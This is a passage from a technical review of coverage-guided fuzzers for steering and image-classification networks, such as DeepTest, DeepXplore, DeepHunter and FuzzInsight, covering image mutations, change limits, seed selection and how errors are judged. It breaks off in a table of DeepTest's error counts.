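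Pixel flipping is the image counterpart of a code fuzzer's bit flip. For example, an eight-bit pixel of road paint with the value 200 is stored as 11001000. Flipping the last bit gives 201, an unnoticeable change, but flipping the first gives 72, which is dark enough to look like asphalt. The same flip turns an asphalt pixel of 80 into 208, which is bright enough to look like paint.

A fuzzer can also flip a whole pixel instead of individual bits, by inverting or replacing its value. Inversion turns a value v into 255 − v, so 200 becomes 55. If the software rescales pixels to lie between −1 and 1, inversion only changes the sign, so the lane line goes from about 0.57 to −0.57. Odena and Goodfellow mention flipping the sign of one pixel as an example of a simple mutation, but the image mutations they implemented are the two kinds of white noise.

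Fuzzers for driving images have mostly avoided the mutations that code fuzzers usually use, such as bit flips. Xie and colleagues considered these for DeepHunter but rejected them because they yield too many meaningless images. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019) changes brightness, contrast and blur, and distinguishes these from another method that alters individual pixels. That method selects the pixels with the help of SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image.

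Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over an image, is the commonly used mutation most similar to pixel flipping. MindArmour's code for *natural noise* draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every pixel. With a factor of 0.1, it turns the pixel black if the number is below −0.9 and white if it is above 0.9, so about 5 per cent of the pixels become black and 5 per cent white. This amounts to pixel flipping by replacement, applied to many pixels at once. Flipping by inversion can change a pixel much less, since it turns a mid-grey of 128 into 127. White noise differs from pixel flipping and salt-and-pepper noise because it usually changes every pixel a little.

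Horizontal mirroring, also often called flipping, keeps every pixel value but reverses the order of the pixels in each row. A left-hand bend becomes a right-hand bend, so the correct steering angle changes from, say, five degrees left to five degrees right. DeepTest, DeepHunter and MindArmour do not list mirroring among their mutations. In the simulation fuzzer of Hu and colleagues, "flip" means reflecting a vehicle's position about the centre of the driving area or switching the state of a traffic light. The simulator then renders the new scene.

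### Fog, rain and snow

Weather is harder to imitate because its effects vary across a scene. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to images by combining several Adobe Photoshop filters. Zhang and colleagues, who inspected the results, describe the fog as a dimmed copy of the original image mixed with a scrambled "smoke" pattern, and the rain as lines laid over the image.

If the fuzzer mixes the image in equal parts with smoke of value 180, a lane line goes from 200 to 190 and the road from 80 to 130. This halves the contrast between them, from 120 to 60, and smoke of the same thickness would halve it anywhere in the picture. Real fog removes more contrast from objects that are further away, so the far end of a lane line disappears first. A network that handles the synthetic fog well may still fail on a foggy road, and the reverse is possible too.

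Zhang and colleagues point out that a camera wet with rain usually gives a blurred picture, which added lines do not reproduce. They also note that simple filters cannot reproduce snow, since it changes the road and the roadside trees in different ways. Their main worry is that if a network fails on an unrealistic image, the tester cannot easily tell whether the network or the image is at fault. The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) repeats these objections. Tian and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that their rain and fog may not be exactly reproducible in reality because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops. They expect better image processing to narrow the gap.

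DeepRoad replaces the filters with UNIT, a trained image generator. UNIT learns from two sets of pictures, such as sunny roads and snowy roads, and doesn't need photographs of the same place in both kinds of weather. For each set, it has an encoder that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and a generator that turns such a list back into a picture. Training pushes both encoders to produce the same numbers for the same content. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a sunny picture with the sunny encoder and decodes the result with the snowy generator.

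Training uses three penalties. The first applies if a picture changes when it passes through its own encoder and generator. The second applies if another network, the discriminator, can distinguish a generated snowy picture from a real one. The third applies if a picture translated to snow and back differs from the original. This last penalty helps preserve the layout of the road.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 frames of hard rain from two YouTube videos, 29 and 69 minutes long, and combined them with sunny images from Udacity. They manually removed the rain frames that showed windscreen wipers. This probably made training easier, but it also makes the generated rain images unlikely to show wipers, which a camera behind a windscreen would regularly see.

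DeepRoad's generated pictures look much more like real weather than DeepTest's do. The team considers them hard to distinguish from real ones, based on a visual comparison of sample pictures with the video frames. However, a tester can raise DeepTest's brightness constant in steps of 10 until the network fails, while DeepRoad makes only one snowy version of each image and has no setting for the depth of the snow. None of the three penalties refers to lane lines, so the generator might fade a line or cover it with snow, as real snow does. A steering network's error on that picture would then be hard to judge.

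### Limits on how far an image may change

A single mild mutation rarely makes a road unrecognisable, but a fuzzer mutates images it has already mutated, so the changes add up. Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off between tiny changes, which keep an image meaningful but seldom expose a fault, and large ones, which produce many meaningless failures.

DeepHunter draws on eight mutations: contrast, brightness, blur and noise, which change pixel values, and the four affine transformations. It allows only one affine transformation in the whole history of an image, on the assumption that one cautious shift or rotation leaves the meaning intact but several might not. Value changes can follow one another as long as the result stays within a limit. The limit uses two measures of the difference between images: L0, the number of pixels that changed, and L∞, the largest change to any pixel. With two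 constants α and β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the contrast factor and brightness constant above), the rule is

- if L0 < α × number of pixels, any change is allowed;
- otherwise, L∞ must be below β × 255.

If a mutation breaks the rule, DeepHunter tries another, and after a fixed number of failures it returns the image unchanged. It measures differences from the original seed or, if the image has had an affine transformation, from the version just after that step. Without this exception, the rule would reject harmless shifts, because moving a picture by ten pixels changes almost every pixel value wherever there is any detail.

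If α is 0.02, β is 0.2, and the image has 240 × 320 = 76,800 pixels, the fuzzer may change up to 1,535 pixels by any amount. If it changes more pixels than that, each pixel's value must change by less than 51. The following results apply this rule to a picture of plain road with one lane line, 3 pixels wide and 200 pixels long.

| Mutation | Pixels changed | Largest change | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
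| Brightness raised by 60 | 76,800 | 60 | No |
| Five-pixel averaging blur across the line | 1,400 | 48 | Yes |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, factor 0.1 | About 7,700 | 200 | No |
| Lane line painted over with road colour | 600 | 120 | Yes |

The rule relies on a count of changed pixels, so it forbids a lighting change that would not trouble a driver but permits removing the only lane line. The count does not reflect that a small object can be the most important thing in a road image.

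*DLFuzz* (2018) describes a fuzzer that keeps a mutated image only if it improves coverage and its L2 distance from the original, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is acceptable. L2 distance barely distinguishes erasing a lane line from a slight change in brightness. Painting over the line gives a distance of about 2,940, and brightening the whole image by a barely visible 10 gives about 2,770.

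Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, make a similar criticism of DeepHunter's limits: they keep images visually close but do not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. CAGFuzz creates its variants with CycleGAN, another generator that translates between two sets of pictures. It translates each image into the other set and back, which leaves small differences. The program then feeds the original and the variant to the classifier VGG-19 and takes the outputs of its last layer as a description of each. It keeps the variant if the cosine similarity of the two descriptions exceeds 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.)

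This test comes closer to comparing meaning, but it relies on one network to judge the test images for another. CAGFuzz was designed for image classification, where the meaning of an image is largely the object in it. A classifier trained to name objects might represent a road with a lane line and a road without one in nearly the same way, so the test could miss a change that matters for lane keeping.

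In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) drop strict limits on pixel changes. They argue that such limits suit adversarial testing, which looks for the smallest disturbance that fools a network, but may exclude the wide-ranging changes that weather, lighting and motion cause. Fog, for example, alters almost every pixel, often by a lot. Their fuzzer changes brightness and contrast and adds fog, rain, motion blur and zoom blur. They tested it on classifiers of digits, traffic signs and everyday objects.

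The argument is persuasive for road images because the pixel limits worked so poorly in the example. But without a limit on the finished image, its plausibility depends on which mutations the fuzzer uses, their ranges, and how many it stacks. For example, DeepTest's contrast factor of 3.0 imitates a real phenomenon but can still erase a lane line.

### How much coverage each mutation adds

Tian and colleagues applied their seven simple mutations, each at ten settings, to 1,000 randomly chosen test images, producing 70,000 variants. For each image, they compared the neurons active after a mutation with those active before it. The table gives the median increase in active neurons per image, with the percentage increase in brackets.

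| Mutation | Chauffeur, convolutional part | Epoch | Rambo, first part | Rambo, second part | Rambo, third part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 147 (99%) | 65 (155%) | 143 (29%) | 167 (38%) | 2,315.5 (263%) |
| Shear | 168 (113%) | 167 (398%) | 48 (10%) | 132 (30%) | 1,472 (167%) |
| Rotation | 199 (134%) | 81 (193%) | 70 (14%) | 13 (3%) | 786.5 (89%) |
| Brightness | 100 (67%) | 113 (269%) | 67 (14%) | 104 (24%) | 585 (66%) |
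| Contrast | 120 (80%) | 75 (179%) | 47 (10%) | 100 (23%) | 159 (18%) |
| Blur | 41 (28%) | 9 (21%) | 18 (4%) | 23 (5%) | 269.5 (31%) |
| Scaling | 1 (0.67%) | 39 (93%) | 2 (0.41%) | 5 (1%) | 32 (4%) |

The percentages are large partly because a single image activates so few neurons. Epoch's figures imply that an unaltered image activates about 42 of 2,500 neurons, so the 398 per cent gain from shear is 167 neurons, or 7 per cent of the network. Gains for single images also overstate what a mutation adds to a whole test set, since other seeds may already have activated the same neurons. For a typical image, translation more than triples the number of active neurons in Rambo's third part, but 100 unaltered seeds together already activate nearly all the neurons in that part.

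Different mutations also activate different neurons. To measure this, the researchers took pairs of variants of the same image and calculated the Jaccard distance between the sets of neurons that each activated:

distance = 1 − (neurons active for both) / (neurons active for at least one)

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no neuron in common. The median was 0.53 for Chauffeur's convolutional part and 0.67 for Epoch, so in these networks, of the neurons activated by at least one of two mutations, typically fewer than half were activated by both. Coverage per image kept rising as the researchers added more kinds of mutation, which supports combining them.

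Chauffeur's LSTM was the exception, with a median distance of 0.002. No mutation raised its median count by more than two neurons.

Rotation added the most neurons to coverage in Chauffeur's convolutional part, shear in Epoch, and translation in all three parts of Rambo, so a ranking from one network does not reliably predict the ranking for another. All three mutations are affine transformations, which move the lane lines. Blur ranked fifth or lower in every case, although a five-pixel averaging blur reduces a narrow line's contrast by 40 per cent. A fuzzer that chose mutations by coverage gain alone would therefore spend most of its time shifting and tilting the road, and comparatively little making the lines harder to see.

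## How coverage steers the search for new test images

A fuzzer can use coverage to decide which mutated images to keep and which images and mutations to try next. DeepTest uses a greedy search for both decisions, accepting any mutated image that immediately increases coverage and never reconsidering that choice.

### DeepTest's greedy search

Tian and colleagues keep the images to be mutated on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the most recently added item. At the start, the stack holds all the seeds.

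1. Take the top image off the stack, clear the list of successful mutations and set the count of failures to zero.
2. Choose two mutations. The first is the oldest entry on the list of successful mutations, which the program removes from the list, or a random mutation if the list is empty. The second is always random, as are the settings of both.
3. Apply both mutations to the image and run the network on the result.
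4. If coverage rises, keep the new image, put it on the stack and add both mutations to the list. Otherwise, add one to the count of failures.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the failures reach a set limit, then return to step 1. The search ends when the stack is empty.

Suppose the first try on a road image combines a shear with a blur and activates 12 new neurons. The next try on the same image will start with a shear and the one after that with a blur, each paired with a random second mutation. The program stores the kind of mutation but not its setting, so after a shear of −0.2 works, the program may next try one of −0.9. It also doesn't check which of the two mutations activated the new neurons, so it favors the blur as much as the shear even if the blur contributed nothing.

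Once an image reaches its limit of failed attempts, the search moves on to the newest variant. Mutations therefore accumulate at two per generation, so a fifth-generation image has gone through ten. The published algorithm's only condition for keeping an image is that it raises coverage, so a series of gains can lead the search to images that no longer look like a road.

Tian and colleagues ran the search on 100 seeds and compared it with 7,000 unguided images made from the same seeds.

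| Network | 100 seeds | 7,000 unguided images | Guided search | Images kept by guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% | 254 |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 221 |
| Rambo, first part | 44% | 57% | 64% | 864 for the whole network |
| Rambo, second part | 30% | 58% | 70% | (as above) |
| Rambo, third part | 97% | 97% | 98% | (as above) |

The guided sets reach higher coverage with a few hundred images instead of 7,000. For Chauffeur, each kept image added 2.3 neurons on average to those the seeds had activated, while the unguided set needed about 17 images per additional neuron. A small set is easier for people to inspect and for testers to rerun on every new version of a network.

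The size of the set understates the work of the search because it excludes discarded candidates. The algorithm processes each seed and each kept image until the number of candidates discarded for that image reaches a limit. Chauffeur has 354 seeds and kept images in total, so a limit of 20 would mean 7,080 discarded candidates, about as many images as in the whole unguided set.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. Each unguided image had one mutation applied to an original seed, while the guided search applied two at a time and built on earlier variants. Stacking mutations might raise coverage even if the program kept images at random. A fair control would stack mutations in the same way but select images without using coverage.

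### Gradient ascent in DeepXplore

DeepTest finds useful changes to an image by trial and error. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, calculates them from gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

The program needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It picks one of them, network j, at random and tries to make it disagree with the others while also activating an unused neuron n. For classifiers that all assign the seed to class c, it maximises

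objective(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × f_n(x), with the sum over all networks k except j

The terms have the following roles.

- F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c for image x. The sum favours changes that leave the other networks' answers as they were.
- F_j(x)[c] is the same probability for network j. Because of the minus sign, the objective rises as network j becomes less sure of the original class. A larger λ₁ gives this more weight.
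- f_n(x) is the output of neuron n, which the program picks at random from those not yet activated. A larger λ₂ shifts the search from disagreement towards coverage.

Suppose three networks assign an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 for "car", and network j is the third. If the unused neuron outputs 0.3, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.4 and raises the neuron's output to 0.6, the objective rises to 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.4 + 0.06 = 1.26. The third network may now give another class a higher probability than "car".

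Each step moves the image a little way in the direction that raises the objective fastest:

new image = old image + s × gradient

Large values of s can make the search overshoot, and small ones make it slow. Once network j disagrees with the others, the program saves the image, records the newly active neurons and moves to the next seed. It does not mutate the saved images further.

The formula uses class probabilities, which a steering network does not output. For steering, the first two terms have to use the predicted angles instead, so that the search pushes network j's prediction in one direction and the other networks' predictions in the opposite direction.

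Without restrictions, gradient ascent would change every pixel separately and produce something like noise, so Pei and colleagues limit the changes it can make. To imitate a change in lighting, the program averages the gradient over all pixels, then brightens them all equally if the average is positive or darkens them all equally if it is negative. For example, if four pixels had gradients of 0.4, −0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, the average would be −0.1, and the program would darken all four. Here the gradient only determines whether to brighten or darken the image, and a fuzzer without gradients could find that out by trying both. The gradient is more useful when the program imitates dirt on the lens, because it then determines whether darkening a particular small patch would help.

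The coverage term fails for some of the neurons it is meant to activate. If the input to a ReLU neuron is well below zero, the output stays at zero after any small change to the image, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. The term works for neurons whose output is above zero but still below the threshold.

Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on fifteen networks, only three of which steered cars. The images and files it generated achieved on average 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs. Generating one input that caused an error took about a second on a laptop.

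DeepXplore needs access to the weights and several networks for the same task. DeepTest needs one network and its activations, and it can use any mutation that image software offers, even when no gradient is available, as with fog effects.

### Which seed comes next

DeepTest keeps images on a stack and always continues with the newest one. Fuzzers that keep a queue of seeds and mutants usually pick from it at random, giving some entries a higher probability.

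In TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow favour recent additions. If input k joined the queue at time t_k, the probability of picking it at time t is

p(k) = e^(t_k − t) / Σ e^(t_i − t), summed over all inputs i in the queue

If one input joins per unit of time and the queue is long, the newest input has a 63 per cent chance of being picked, the next 23 per cent and the third 9 per cent. The newest five account for more than 99 per cent of the picks. Odena and Goodfellow reason that recent inputs are more likely to lead to new coverage. They found that picking uniformly at random also worked acceptably but was slower.

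A mutant joins the queue if its activations are far enough from those of all earlier inputs. TensorFuzz checks this with a fast approximate search for the nearest earlier activations. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from recording only the last layer (before the conversion to probabilities) or the layer before it. In a steering network, the last layer outputs the steering angle, so testers would have to record an earlier layer to detect images that produce the same angle through different activations.

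Odena and Goodfellow also compared their fuzzer with random search, a comparison that DeepTest lacks. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce an invalid number. The fuzzer found an input that triggered this fault in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. In a second test, they stored a classifier's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, which changed none of its answers on 10,000 test digits. The fuzzer found small alterations that made the two versions disagree for about 70 per cent of the seeds it tried, and random search again found none. Coverage evidently helped to find rare numerical faults, but a steering network can misread a road without having such a fault.

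DeepHunter, by Xie and colleagues, handles images in batches because a network can process many at once. It favours batches it has rarely used. If f(B) is the number of times the fuzzer has picked batch B, the chance of selecting it is

P(B) = 1 − f(B)/γ, if f(B) < (1 − p_min) × γ

P(B) = p_min, otherwise

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2, a new batch gets a value of 1, a batch used 8 times gets 0.6, and a batch used 16 times or more gets 0.2. Because the value never falls below p_min, the fuzzer can still pick old batches.

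Within a batch, DeepHunter gives more mutations to images that have changed less so far. It calculates the total pixel change that its limit β allows and subtracts the change already made to the image. For a 240 × 320 pixel image and β = 0.2, the total allowed is 51 × 76,800 = 3,916,800. Brightening every pixel by 30 uses 2,304,000 of this and leaves 41 per cent.

DeepHunter moves mutants that cause an error to a separate list. The others form a new batch, which joins the queue if it raises coverage as a whole, so one image that activates a new neuron can bring in many that add no coverage.

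When coverage stops rising, the fuzzer adds no new batches and can no longer build on its own mutants. Xie and colleagues saw this with ResNet-20, which classifies everyday objects. Guided by neuron coverage, DeepHunter added no batches after the first 24 and found no errors, although it had 24 hours to run. Guided by KMNC, which saturates much later, it found about 7,000 errors in the same network.

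Fuzzers also differ in what they count as a rise in coverage. DeepTest compares a mutant with the combined coverage of all earlier images, while CAGFuzz, the generator-based fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, compares it only with the image it came from. If the original activates 50 neurons and the mutant 60, CAGFuzz keeps the mutant even if earlier images had already activated all 60.

Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, pursue the KMNC, NBC and SNAC criteria at once. They argue that the criteria conflict because KMNC counts outputs inside a neuron's training range and the other two count outputs outside it. This is true of a single image, but a test set can include images of both kinds. Their evolutionary algorithm combines and alters recipes that specify which areas of an image to mutate, how,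 and how strongly. A recipe could, for example, darken one patch of road and leave the rest unchanged. Giving already-used images a lower chance of selection raised coverage more in the later rounds than picking images at random did.

### A comparison of 84 configurations

FuzzInsight tests how much these choices matter. Vekariya and colleagues combined seven coverage criteria with three ways of choosing seeds and ran every combination on four image datasets, for 84 configurations in total. The datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and 100 kinds of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100). All the networks were classifiers rather than driving networks.

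Vekariya and colleagues started each campaign from every test image that the network classified correctly and ran it for 15,000 iterations. If a mutant caused a misclassification, the fuzzer saved it and removed it from the queue. Other mutants stayed in the queue only if they raised coverage, which for the surprise-based criteria meant scoring higher than the parent image. This rule favors increasingly strange images, and the researchers set no limit on the total change to an image.

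They first measured the share of starting seeds that yielded at least one error. Their method, Equalized Sampling, takes the next seed from the queue unless the fuzzer has used that seed's parent more than 100 times. On average, 77.58 per cent of the seeds yielded an error with this method, compared with 64.61 per cent with DeepHunter's method and 6.99 per cent with TensorFuzz's.

The low figure for TensorFuzz results largely from how it selects inputs. In Vekariya and colleagues' description, which differs from Odena and Goodfellow's, the fuzzer takes the five newest entries and one drawn at random from the whole queue, then picks one of the six at random. Only about 2,500 of 15,000 picks therefore come from the draw from the whole queue. Even without repeats, these could reach only about a tenth of the 24,166 house-number seeds.

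Equalized Sampling had a large advantage over DeepHunter for traffic signs (83.10 against 65.00 per cent) but a negligible one for house numbers (48.82 against 48.10 per cent). Vekariya and colleagues suggest that this is because many house-number seeds fail to trigger new coverage. A simpler reason may be that 15,000 iterations, at one seed each, can reach at most 62 per cent of the 24,166 seeds.

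It is also unclear how much the cap of 100 contributes. Varying it between 50 and 250 changed seed use by about one per cent. With 15,000 picks and at least 7,400 seeds, each seed was picked at most about twice on average, far below the cap, so the benefit may come from taking seeds in turn.

The criteria differed far more in running time than in results. The fastest was latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which measures how far an image's last-layer outputs lie from the average for its class in training. A campaign with LSCD took about 128 minutes on average. Likelihood-based surprise coverage took 148 minutes, and a version of surprise coverage that adjusts the distance for the spread of each class (MDSC) took 152. Neuron coverage took about 18.6 hours, and KMNC, with 1,500 sections per neuron, took about 52.5 hours.

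The gap in running time between neuron coverage and LSCD grows with the size of the network because neuron-by-neuron criteria have more neurons to check. With the small digit classifier, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and LSCD took 112. With the large network for CIFAR-100, neuron coverage took about 40 hours and LSCD took 126 minutes.

Vekariya and colleagues then measured each set of misclassified images with all the criteria. The results for traffic signs, in per cent, include the following.

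| Images measured | Neuron coverage | KMNC | SNAC | Likelihood-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 52.17 | 75.62 | 4.28 | 49.10 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 81.78 | 83.07 | 34.62 | 28.70 |
| Guided by KMNC | 83.43 | 84.83 | 37.03 | 22.70 |
| Guided by likelihood-based surprise | 84.81 | 86.74 | 39.51 | 32.50 |
| Guided by LSCD | 85.57 | 87.89 | 41.20 | 33.90 |

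Fuzzing guided by LSCD produced higher neuron coverage than fuzzing guided by neuron coverage itself on all four sets of images. Surprise coverage fell below that of the original images even when it guided the search, probably because a set of only misclassified images contains few ordinary ones, so the buckets for low surprise stay empty.

The similar results could mean that all seven criteria guide the search well, or that the results depend mostly on the mutations and little on the guidance. The study does not show which explanation is correct, because all 84 of its configurations used coverage to guide the search.

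Finally, Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on the misclassified images that one criterion had produced and tested them on images produced with others.

| Image set | Starting seeds | Accuracy on fuzzed images before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9,860 | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| House numbers | 24,166 | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| Traffic signs | 12,593 | 1.13% | 77.94% |
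| Everyday objects and animals | 7,400 | 0.39% | 85.44% |

The average gain is 77.53 percentage points. The starting figures are low because the fuzzer had selected images that the networks misclassified. The retraining and test images also came from the same mutations and the same pool of seeds. The gain therefore shows that the networks learned to handle this kind of alteration, but the study did not test them on real fog or rain.

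Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed after retraining. Vekariya and colleagues report an average loss of 0.37 points and a maximum of 2.35, but elsewhere in the study they give losses of up to 3.1 points for traffic signs. This check is weaker than it seems because the retraining images were altered copies of the same test images, so a network was less likely to lose accuracy on them.

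The choice of seeds had a larger effect than the choice of criterion. On CIFAR-100, retraining with images from Equalized Sampling raised accuracy on fuzzed images by 84.05 points, 6.65 more than with DeepHunter's method and 60.10 more than with TensorFuzz's. Retraining with TensorFuzz's images also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 42.77 points, probably because TensorFuzz's images came from so few seeds.

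### From classifiers to driving networks

The warning about neglected seeds should apply to driving networks, since a fuzzer picks from its queue the same way whatever the network's task. But the share of seeds used would be less informative, because neighbouring frames of a driving video show almost the same scene. A fuzzer could use thousands of seeds from one sunny stretch of road and neglect the only tunnel. Testers would do better to count the scenes or road types that receive mutations.

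The saving in computation carries over only partly to steering networks. LSCD and MDSC compare an image with others of its class, but steering angles have no classes. A tester could divide the angles into ranges and treat each as a class, but the results would depend on where the ranges begin and end. Likelihood-based surprise coverage needs no classes and took almost as little computation, so it is the most promising of the three for steering. The saving might be smaller than on CIFAR-100 because some steering networks are small. Epoch has 2,500 neurons, while Xie and colleagues counted 12,426 in a similar classifier. Vekariya and colleagues leave networks that locate objects in an image to future work because these networks have more complex internal outputs.

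The retraining figures do not carry over to steering networks at all. A traffic sign keeps its label in fog, so the fuzzer can check the network's output for every mutant against the original label. With a steering network, someone has to decide how many degrees of deviation count as an error. That decision also affects the search if the fuzzer removes failures from its queue, as DeepHunter and FuzzInsight do. A strict tolerance would remove many images after one mild mutation, while a loose one would leave them in the queue to be mutated further.

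## How errors are recognised, and what was found in steering networks

The Udacity recordings pair each original image with the steering angle a human driver applied. DeepTest alters these images, for example by adding fog, and no driver's angle was recorded for the altered versions, so they have no recorded correct answer. Guo and colleagues define a network's error as a deviation from the expected output for a given input, and they describe collecting the labels needed for this comparison as costly and labour-intensive.

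Labelling the mutants by hand would be hard, because few people could look at a photograph of a bend and say whether the front wheels should be at four degrees or seven, and both may be safe. A rule that gives the right angle is also hard to write because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a detailed specification would amount to recreating a human driver's logic.

Fuzzers recognise errors by comparing outputs. DeepXplore compares several networks' outputs for the same image, while DeepTest compares one network's output for a mutated image with the steering angle recorded for the original image.

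### Disagreement between networks

DeepXplore uses differential testing to recognise errors. In this method, testers run several programs that should do the same job and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. Testers have long used it on C compilers and PDF viewers. In driving, if one network steers left and the others steer right on the same input, at least one is probably wrong.

Pei and colleagues tried this on their three variants of DAVE-2. In each run they used 2,000 randomly chosen test images as seeds and allowed the program only to brighten or darken the whole picture. It found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that caused disagreement for the three networks, and took about half a second to find the first. In one example, a network steers left on a bend but steers right, towards the guard rail, when the picture is slightly darker. The researchers call this a crash, but the network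 only produced a steering angle for a still image.

These counts amount to 86 to 97 per cent of the seeds, but they do not measure how often the networks would disagree on a real road. The search deliberately pushes one network's answer away from the others', and Pei and colleagues state no limit on how bright or dark a picture may become, except that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. They also do not state how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement. Classifiers disagree when they name different classes, but two steering networks will almost never output exactly the same angle, so the count depends on a tolerance, and one degree could give a very different result from ten.

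The method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues think this rarely matters because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Their own three driving networks were less independent, since all of them followed the DAVE-2 design and learned from the same Udacity recordings. If those recordings contained no snow, none of the networks learned to drive in it.

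Networks that are too similar also make disagreements hard to find. Pei and colleagues tested pairs of small digit classifiers trained on 60,000 images. When the two training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by one image, it found none within 1,000 steps. A developer checking a slightly revised network may therefore get little help from comparing it with the old one.

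Disagreement between networks also does not show which one is wrong. For digits, Pei and colleagues labelled 100 images by majority vote, added them to the training data and retrained the classifiers. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than when they added other kinds of images. They did not retrain the driving networks.

### DeepTest's metamorphic relation

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's outputs for related inputs. Tian and colleagues give the example of a program p that adds two numbers. A tester who does not know the sum of a and b can still check that p(a, b) equals p(a, 0) + p(b, 0).

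For steering, they assume that lighting, weather, blur and small affine transformations should not change the angle much. The strictest version of this rule would require the same angle for the seed and the mutant. It would raise many false alarms, because a car can safely tolerate small variations in steering. DeepTest therefore uses a looser rule:

(h − m)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here h is the human driver's angle for the seed, m is the network's angle for the mutant, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ, and a smaller value flags more images.

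The rule does not use the network's output for the seed image, so it does not measure how much the mutation changed the steering. Suppose the human drove straight ahead, so h is 0, and the limit on the difference between h and m is 0.55. If the network outputs 0.6 for both the clear and the foggy image, DeepTest reports an error even though the fog changed nothing. If the network outputs −0.5 for the clear image and 0.5 for the foggy one, the mutant passes even though the fog changed the steering angle by 25 degrees.

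The rule also allows worse networks larger misses, because the limit grows with the network's own error. With the errors that Tian and colleagues measured and λ = 5, Rambo can miss the human's angle by up to 12.5 degrees before the rule counts an error, Chauffeur by 13.7 and Epoch by 17.7. So a lower error count for Epoch would not show that it steers better.

### How many degrees the rule allows

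Chauffeur's limit follows from its error of 0.06:

(h − m)² ≤ 5 × 0.06 = 0.3

|h − m| ≤ √0.3 ≈ 0.55

Since Tian and colleagues divide angles by 25, this is 13.7 degrees. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 13.7 degrees drives in a circle with a radius of about 11.5 metres. On a straight road, it would be a metre off course after travelling about five metres.

Tian and colleagues give 0.06 as the mean squared error (MSE) that Rambo's developers reported, but the figure is probably a root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) reports that the Udacity competition ranked entries by RMSE. Rambo scored 0.056 on the private leaderboard, which rounds to 0.06, and the winning entry scored 0.051.

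Other results also make a true mean squared error of 0.06 unlikely. It would mean a root mean squared error of 0.245, nearly twice the 0.133 that Oinar and Kim measured for DAVE-2, the weakest model they trained on the Udacity data. Pei and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.0004 to 0.0009 for their driving networks. Both comparisons assume that the teams measured angles on the same scale.

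The two readings lead to very different limits.

| λ | Limit if 0.06 is the mean squared error | Limit if 0.06 is the RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 1.5° |
| 5 | 13.7° | 3.4° |
| 10 | 19.4° | 4.7° |

Even if 0.06 is an RMSE, DeepTest may have applied the looser limit, because the program may have inserted 0.06 into the formula without squaring it. Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.41 for images that broke the rule. That is slightly above 0.3, as one would expect with the looser limit, but they do not say which λ they used for this comparison. The tolerance behind DeepTest's results could thus be about 3 degrees or about 14.

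### The filter for unsuitable mutations

Rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle, so a large change in the network's output need not be a mistake. DeepTest tries to exclude such cases with a filter. For each mutation at each setting, such as rotation by 6 degrees, it calculates the network's mean squared error over all the images altered in that way. It counts errors only if

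|MSE for this mutation and setting − MSE on original images| ≤ ε

With an original error of 0.06 and ε = 0.03, a setting passes if its average error is between 0.03 and 0.09. The reasoning is that the mutation has probably not changed the correct answers if the network still does about as well on average.

But the filter cannot distinguish a mutation that changes the correct answer from one that the network handles badly. If a modest increase in brightness made a network steer badly on most images, the average error would rise and DeepTest would discard the setting. The filter also limits how many errors a setting can contribute. If the average squared error is at most 0.09, and an image counts as an error only when its squared error exceeds 0.3, at most 30 per cent of the images can count as errors.

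Tian and colleagues do not apply the filter to rain and fog, because they assume that these leave the correct steering angle unchanged. They also exempt images produced by the coverage-guided search, because these combine several mutations and the filter assesses one at a time. This second exemption is hard to justify, because the search can stack rotations, shears and shifts, which makes its images among the most likely to need a different steering angle.

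### What DeepTest found

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors in the three networks. The following figures come from Tian and colleagues' tables. The paper's text swaps the totals for rain and fog and gives 821 errors for the guided search instead of 820.

| Mutation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
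| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
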